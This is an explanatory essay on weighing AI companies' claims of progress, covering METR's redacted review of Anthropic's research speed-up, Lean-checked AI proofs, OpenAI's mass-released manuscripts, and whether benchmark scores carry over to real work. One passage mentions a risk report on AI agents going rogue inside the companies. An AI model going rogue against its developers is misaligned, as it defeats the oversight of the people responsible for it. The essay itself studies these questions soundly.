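METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so this can't be the cause of the speed-up. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest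 factor.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. This is separate from the compute that trains the finished models, which METR ruled out. One model of research that he uses is

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its experimental compute, progress is twice as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share falls below half. This split is partly an accounting choice. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit AI with that contribution too. But the distinction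 matters a lot for judging whether the speed-up would continue without more chips.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The same thing had happened in April with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's index rose faster with that model, at 1.86 times the old pace if the new trend started with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times if it started with Opus 4.6. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. It called its interviews with the people who made the advances its most direct evidence, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It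 gave outside reviewers more of those details. METR's later view that other factors mattered in late 2025 fits Anthropic's account, but readers had to wait seven months for this limited support.

Anthropic's forecast in the same document now looks less accurate. Staff said in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. By October, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, and METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. The October figure comes from informal emoji polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence. But if it is even roughly right, Anthropic greatly underestimated how much speeding up individual researchers speeds up overall progress. Cotra roughly calculates that doubling the pace requires a tenfold uplift.

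### What Anthropic removed, and what it told the public

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. METR didn't endorse this reasoning, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

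Readers at least know roughly what is missing. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's own reports have no such table, and METR has compared two of them with evidence the public hasn't seen.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence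 alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was probably right, but its report did not give readers enough evidence to conclude that.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

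The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. The difference mattered because under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, a doubling of pace that is plausibly due to AI counts as "dramatic acceleration", a threshold the company has to watch for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a filing for investors that autumn, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings put the company past that threshold.

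In August, Anthropic's public wording made progress look slower than its private wording did. A company that wants investors to see fast progress and regulators to see low risk has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Outsiders therefore can't correct for a company's bias by always assuming it exaggerates.

### Is the secrecy reasonable?

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If a report showed how much a particular algorithm change had improved training, other developers would know what to try next. People who worry about a race between companies have particular reason to be wary of publishing that. McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. In a post that AP reported, he agreed that AI has sped up Anthropic's research but said the size of the effect is hard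 to determine.

Labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, but those reasons are less convincing for rough totals. A month after the redactions, Anthropic published an upper limit on the training compute of most of its 2026 models. McCandlish admitted that this hurt Anthropic competitively but said that the matter was important enough to justify it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also argued for regulating models from 10²⁵ operations upwards, a change that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That is some reason to believe the published limit, although a low limit also makes Anthropic look efficient. More importantly, Anthropic can publish such figures when it wants to. An approximate range for the growth of its experimental compute would do much to settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli,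 and competitors seem unlikely to learn much from it.

Secrecy undermines some outside assessments more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. That report was about the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. It is harder for companies to be open about the pace of their research, because the evidence for it is largely a list of what works.

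### How far to move on METR's word

Readers can't infer the pace of AI progress from a redaction alone, since Anthropic would want to hide useful research details whether progress was fast or slow. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw the evidence and still concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, which should carry more weight with readers than the redactions themselves.

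How much METR's report of a doubling should change a reader's mind depends on how likely METR would have been to write it if it weren't true. A reader might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's pace has risen by at least half. If she thinks METR would be four times as likely to report a doubling when the pace has risen that much as when it hasn't, she should raise her estimate to 80%. If she thinks METR would be only one and a half times as likely, she should raise it to 60%.

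Something near the higher figure seems fair for the pace. METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic's reports on this subject, and according to Mowshowitz its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. But the data came from Anthropic, and METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Nobody else can repeat METR's work, though none of this suggests that it got the pace wrong.

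The lower figure is about right for the causes, because METR itself describes the 80% as a guess, another explanation is possible, and the reasons are redacted. METR's word should barely move anyone beyond the 1.4 on AI as a whole, because it studied only one company.

Some METR evaluations deserve more trust than others. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR discloses all of this at the top of its summary, but readers who only see the work called an "independent evaluation" in a headline may give it too much weight.

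Readers can also easily mistake repetition of METR's judgement for independent confirmation. Cotra, Mowshowitz and many others have written about the October assessment, but agreement among them adds little because none of them had seen the redacted evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, and moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion after that. He argues partly that more labour has already doubled the pace without a shortage of compute getting in the way. This argument relies on both METR's estimate of the pace, which outsiders can partly check, and its view of the cause, which they can't. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also scaled up its experimental compute, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can do alone.

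## What settled recent disputes over announced breakthroughs?

Some announcements require much less trust than METR's assessment of Anthropic. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was found with AI and is 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to check by eye. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by volunteers in the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a day later that the proof was correct.

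Outsiders found it harder to check most of the breakthroughs that AI companies announced in 2026 in mathematics, biology, computer security and cryptography. The cases differ in what the companies published, who could check it, and how much people now agree on.

### How a proof checker works

Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An ordinary paper leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A Lean proof has to contain every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. Finding a proof can take 150 years, but checking one in Lean is mechanical, so the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on whether the author is a person or an AI.

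People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends four checks:

1. The statement in Lean means the same as the announced theorem.
2. The code compiles, which means that the computer accepts it as a complete program.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one.
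4. The proof is valid.

The first is the hardest to automate. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless author might state it in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That statement compiles, but it is false, so nobody could prove it. A more dangerous slip can produce a statement that is true but much easier to prove than the real theorem.

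Alpöge's proof passed all four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because any one of them can have bugs. In August, Lean's developers had reported a bug that affected the kernel's reliability. Within hours of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) posted a log of his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules had compiled, and one of the independent checkers had taken less than 28 minutes.

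Checking a proof isn't always this easy. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena post's author tried to compile its 13 million lines and ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Definitions can be a bigger obstacle than hardware. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

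### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, also introduced AGMAI, a panel of independent mathematicians that would advise the company on releasing such results. AGMAI asked mathematicians what they thought of a company announcing many results without details, and got over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI recommends how companies should publish results and asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

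OpenAI didn't stop, but on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. It claimed to have solved 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Specialists could now read the arguments, and anyone with a computer could start checking the roughly 45% of papers that came with Lean code.

The Lean code covers less than that percentage suggests. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. For many of the other papers, nobody had done all four checks by mid-November, though the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

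OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after it released them. A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on that argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues call this normal for mathematics at this level.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this could easily be chance, because all three withdrawals came from one error and more than half of the papers had no code. The better reason to trust the Lean papers is that a checker would have rejected a wrong sign that broke the proof. For the other papers, three withdrawals out of about 400 is a low rate so far, but specialists need much longer than two months to read that many.

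### Why the number of attempts still matters

If a model fails 3,000 times and then finds a valid proof, the proof is as good as one found at the first attempt. Selective reporting can inflate a benchmark score, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. It can still mislead readers about what the model usually does.

In August, OpenAI released ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean proofs and a cost estimate of roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same money on without solving them. In October, OpenAI said it had attempted about 4,000 problems, a figure that appeared in press reports such as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The model made some progress on 9.3% of them and, by OpenAI's count, completely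 solved about 6%.

Progress on 372 of 4,000 open research problems is astonishing, but it is a much lower success rate than 372 successes with no failures. Counting the failures also raises the amount of computing used per success. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt took as much as a successful one, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for every problem on which it made progress (3 × 4,000 / 372).

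A success rate also depends on which problems the developer picks. Leech and colleagues point out that 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, is well below the 45% OpenAI had given in an earlier announcement. This is probably because the October list was longer and harder, not because OpenAI's models got much worse at mathematics within weeks.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that most problems got a single prompt, which would leave little room for human help. A proof checker can't confirm how many prompts were used, and outsiders couldn't repeat the attempts because OpenAI hadn't released the model.

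### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's most important physics result came in October, when its AI proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

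OpenAI took the proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, which kept the material private while checking it. Some people objected, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) defends the delay by citing what the committee found. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

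Lean couldn't have caught either problem. The first theorem was valid but wasn't quite the one OpenAI had announced, and logic can't determine whether a paper gives enough credit. Douglas and colleagues had said in early November that they were mainly checking whether the definitions in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lean checked that the proof was valid, while five people determined what it proved. At the end of November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, and said it wouldn't withhold any more material until physicists had agreed on a policy.

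### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. As of early October nobody knew what the new system does, so only laboratory work can show whether it is useful.

The argument since then has been about who found it. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that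 it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

There are at least three explanations. Claude may have found the enzymes largely by itself, Anthropic's staff may have guided it toward them, or information from Copenhagen may have reached it. The DNA is the same in all three cases, so studying the enzymes won't reveal which explanation is right. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could settle who was first. Someone outside Anthropic would need every prompt and instruction the agents received, including those from failed searches, to determine how much humans guided the work.

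For the question of AI's limits, who found the result first matters less than how much people guided Claude. If the Copenhagen team had the result first and Claude found it independently, Claude still did the work of a good research team. Rediscovery would even be a good test, because Claude's answer could be compared with a known one. But if people chose where to look, the discovery shows only that Claude is a fast assistant, which few people doubted.

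### Claude Mythos Preview and the two success rates

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was so much better at hacking than earlier models that only selected organisations could use it, to secure their software. The most quoted evidence was a test in which Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of its attempts, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

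Critics called the comparison misleading. Anthropic had run the test without some of the browser's important defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. Once Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview succeeded in 4.4% of its attempts.

Both percentages are correct, but neither is a good summary. Repeated success with the same two flaws shows that the model can exploit those two reliably, but it is closer to a sample of two flaws than of hundreds. The 4.4% is a better guide to the other flaws in the test. Comparing it with Opus 4.6's 1% isn't quite fair, because Opus 4.6 had the two easy flaws available. It would presumably have done no better without them, so Mythos Preview was still at least four times as successful. The critics' figure therefore also shows an improvement, but a much smaller one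 than 72 to 1.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The second finding fits a report that researchers had found many of the same flaws with much smaller open models. Most outsiders couldn't test Mythos Preview. Later in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, but its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A public user who got a poor result on a security task might have been testing the weaker model.

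### A cryptographic discovery with no details

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

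Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The agency has expert cryptographers and no AI model to sell, so readers don't have to rely only on the word of two companies that both benefit from seeming to have powerful models. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. That move is expensive, so the NSA is unlikely to have urged it to help a company's publicity.

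This makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real. It doesn't show how serious they are, how much the companies' researchers helped, or how many other algorithms the models attacked without success. The public also doesn't know how much of the mathematics the British agency checked itself. The companies have a better reason for secrecy here than Anthropic had for redacting METR's report, because criminals could use the details.

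An earlier case shows the kind of detail readers are missing. In July, Anthropic described cryptographic weaknesses that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. Willison could report that the work cost $100,000 in tokens and that the prompts included "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that someone had to keep telling the model to look past easy findings.

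### Which evidence settled what

| Case | Who could check it | What people can now rely on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts | Anyone for the Lean proofs, specialists for the rest | Many new theorems, three papers withdrawn | Most prompts, and many of the papers without Lean |
| Yang–Mills | Five experts, then everyone | The theorem is the right one and the proof is valid | How much credit belongs to earlier work |
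| CRISPR-like enzymes | Biologists, but only the enzymes | Very little beyond the find itself | Function, priority and human guidance |
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | A real jump in exploiting flaws | The gain in finding them |
| Cryptography | Governments | The weaknesses are real | Their severity, the methods and the failures |

These cases support a rough ranking of evidence that a result is correct, from strongest to weakest:

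1. a computer-checked proof of a statement that experts have vetted
2. a published result that specialists can read or test for themselves
3. confirmation by a competent outside body that saw evidence the public can't see
4. the developer's own figures, with the conditions of the test
5. an announcement without details, like OpenAI's in September

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar order for AI systems that do research. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by programs that anyone can run and physical experiments, with human judgment and the opinions of AI models near the bottom. The cases from 2026 suggest placing human experts higher when the question is what a result means. The Yang–Mills committee, for example, answered a question of that kind, which no proof checker could have done.

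Even a result at the top of this ranking can leave open how it was produced. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show whether the AI or Alpöge wrote the 17 million lines. To find out what the AI contributed, an outsider needs the prompts, the record of the work and the failed attempts, which developers publish less often than code. Of 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

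### Possible is not the same as faster

A verified breakthrough refutes the claim that the task in question is beyond AI's limits. Anyone who said that AI would never help to prove the Riemann hypothesis was wrong, and later events can't change that. If people turn out to have done much of the work, a sceptic can still say that AI couldn't have done it alone.

The mathematical results are also strong evidence against stagnation. OpenAI's model made progress on hundreds of problems that anyone could have tried with earlier models. If GPT-5 could have done the same in 2025, someone would very likely have noticed.

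They say much less about the rate of progress. OpenAI published ten results in August and made progress on 372 problems by October, which looks like a 37-fold increase in about two months. But the number of solved problems is the number attempted multiplied by the success rate, and OpenAI didn't say how many it attempted in August. Here are three possibilities:

| Problems attempted in August (assumed) | Success rate in August | October's rate of 9.3% in comparison |
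|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | Less than a fifth as high |
| 100 | 10% | About the same |
| 1,000 | 1% | About nine times as high |

Even with the missing number, the comparison would be poor. The August problems had gone at least ten years without progress on the main result, and the October list may have been easier or harder. OpenAI could measure the rate of improvement by giving the August model the same 4,000 problems with the same computing budget. Showing that progress is speeding up would also take a third model, because two models give only one rate.

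Testing next year's model only on the problems that remain unsolved would be misleading. Suppose the new model could make progress on 600 of the original 4,000 problems, or 15%, including all 372 from October. It would then succeed on 228 of the 3,628 that are left, or 6.3%. The published success rate would fall from 9.3% to 6.3% even though the model had become much better, and someone would surely take the drop as evidence that AI had hit its limits.

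## Do gains on benchmarks appear in real work?

Few jobs have anything like a proof checker, so a sceptic can accept every AI result in mathematics and still hold the usefulness version of the limits claim. This version says that scores keep rising while people get little more out of the models at work. In November 2026, Naam argued in detail for something close to this by comparing METR's time horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google.

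Naam used the horizon at 80% success, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes four times out of five. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the horizons people would expect from METR's chart. These were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of runaway progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam concluded that AI is impressive at real work but far less capable than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing.

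He also compared the companies' internal horizons with the 26.7 hours that the best models should have reached on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These ratios are about four times as large as the first pair, probably because the 26.7 hours belongs to the best models from any company. The earlier ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they match each company's data with its own model.

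### How the companies count

Naam's figure for OpenAI comes from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which the company published on 18 November. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, describes the method. An AI classifier goes through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

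The first two columns of rates below show how often agents finished tasks without human help, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The horizons are rough estimates calculated from those rates.

| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
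| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation uses METR's equation, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands. For October, the log-odds of success are ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16 in the shorter band and ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62 in the longer one, so doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by 0.46. A success rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, which requires tasks about a third of a doubling shorter than 2.8 hours. A rate of 80% corresponds to 1.39, which requires tasks 3.4 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or about 16 minutes. That is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But 16 minutes is far outside the two bands, so a small change in the slope would change the estimate a lot.

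Naam took Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October. Google DeepMind's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with people still involved.

### Does a 33-fold gap mean what it seems to mean?

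In an addendum, Naam answers three objections: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some real tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead matters little for the figures of 33 and 41, because each compares a company with itself.

The objection about the ECI is stronger, because Naam's long horizons are conversions, not METR measurements. METR reports a horizon of about a work week at 50% success for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon at 80% was about a tenth of its horizon at 50%. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is a bit under four hours, which is still nearly 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

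A fairly small share of impossible requests would halve Naam's ratio. METR picks tasks that it believes can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there. If 15% of requests at OpenAI are impossible for anyone, the October success rates on the rest become 54% and 41%, and the horizon at 80% rises from 16 minutes to about 33.

The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no background could do in two hours. People who know the code can be much faster. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster, and OpenAI's researchers presumably know their own code. In September, OpenAI described its classifier's estimate only as the time "a human" would take. If that means one of its researchers, converting METR's hours to the same measure reduces the 33 to between 1.8 and 6.6. If it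 means a newcomer, the 33 doesn't change.

Critics of METR have used the same figures against it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that METR's human times are inflated, partly because it paid people by the hour. It also offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the larger one. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent 25–75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. By Witkin's argument, METR's horizons are too long, while a defender of METR would say that Naam compared times that were measured differently. In either case, much of the gap may come from the people who were timed rather than from the AI.

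Human help makes a difference too. In the six months covered by OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the same was true in March, agents that finished 13% of such tasks alone finished at least 26% with help. METR's models also work alone, but they start with complete instructions. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in because the model is stuck or because the original request was vague.

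We therefore can't use Naam's ratio to measure how much benchmarks overstate what AI can do. The plain success rates are better evidence for his side. In October, OpenAI's agents working alone failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It is wrong to read a horizon of a week as "AI can do a week of my job," and METR has warned against doing so. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

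### Real work improved too, but by how much?

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. On the rough figures in the table, OpenAI's horizon at 80% rose by less than a third in seven months. At 50% it rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is only a little slower than the 129-day doubling time in METR's October data. The 50% figure is also more reliable here because it is close to tasks that OpenAI measured.

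Success on both bands at least doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that gains on tests never reach real work. But by October OpenAI's researchers were also delegating different tasks, and they may have learned which ones to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only these two jobs and never got better at either, overall success would still rise from 25% to 46% as monitoring grew from 0% to 39% of the work.

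This is an extreme example, but OpenAI said in September that monitoring was one of the uses growing notably. The company could largely resolve the question by publishing success rates for each type of task and recalculating October's total with March's mix of tasks. If the total still doubles, the agents improved at the same kinds of work. Changes in difficulty within a type could still distort the comparison, and might hide progress, because researchers give harder tasks to agents they trust more.

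### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial can show how long the same work would have taken without AI, which company records can't. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they already knew, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

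This trial was decent evidence about 16 experts using the models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It isn't evidence about models released since, though people still cite it as proof that AI doesn't help programmers. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more likely to be of lasting interest.

METR then ran a follow-up. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, found that more recent models probably do speed developers up materially. METR also said this type of trial is no longer reliable.

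Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes but makes no difference to the other six. AI saves three hours out of ten, but if the developer holds back those four tasks, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than in its raw data.

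Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Someone who used to finish three tasks in three hours may now start all three together and finish them all in two hours. Each task then takes two hours instead of one, so the developer would appear to work half as fast with AI in a trial that timed each task separately.

The change from a slowdown to a speed-up is evidence that some of the gains on coding benchmarks carried over to real programming. We can't say how much carried over, because the people who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay out of the second trial.

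### What workers think they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed differ from gains in value because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed-up looks enormous, but the project didn't much need a dashboard, and the researcher would probably never have built one without AI.

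On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. They gave all three answers on the same day, so the apparent progress may arise because people who believe AI is improving give lower figures for the past. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group.

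METR examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. It was suspicious of two others and lacked enough information on another two. It thought the seventh had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but suspected that the quantity of this person's work had grown more than its value.

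OpenAI's staff gave a similar figure in answer to a different question. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent among 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each is worth about 1.7 times as much. The trade was hypothetical, though, so this figure is not a measurement of actual gains.

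### Clean tests and slow adoption

A model can do well on a benchmark and disappoint at work because the benchmark leaves out much of what makes work hard. METR listed several such differences in its original study of time horizons, and Witkin built much of his case on them:

- A computer scores the tasks, which excludes most work that calls for judgement.
- The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone.
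- It rarely has to save a limited resource.
- A single mistake is rarely fatal.
- Nothing changes unless the model changes it.

METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half. METR has since found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the main project. Its November tests included scoring philosophical arguments, another task without a clear right answer, and Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people.

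All of this is good evidence that scores overstate how useful models are at any given moment, but not that their usefulness has stopped growing. Models could start lower on messy work and improve just as fast. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons varied widely.

Witkin also argues against the trend. Suppose a short task takes everyone 10 minutes, while a long one takes METR's contractors 10 hours but a specialist only 2. The long task is then 5.9 doublings longer than the short one by the contractors' times, but 3.6 by the specialist's. A doubling time of four months based on contractors' times would become more than six and a half months based on specialists' times. That would still be rapid progress, and nobody has timed enough specialists to know whether the effect is this large.

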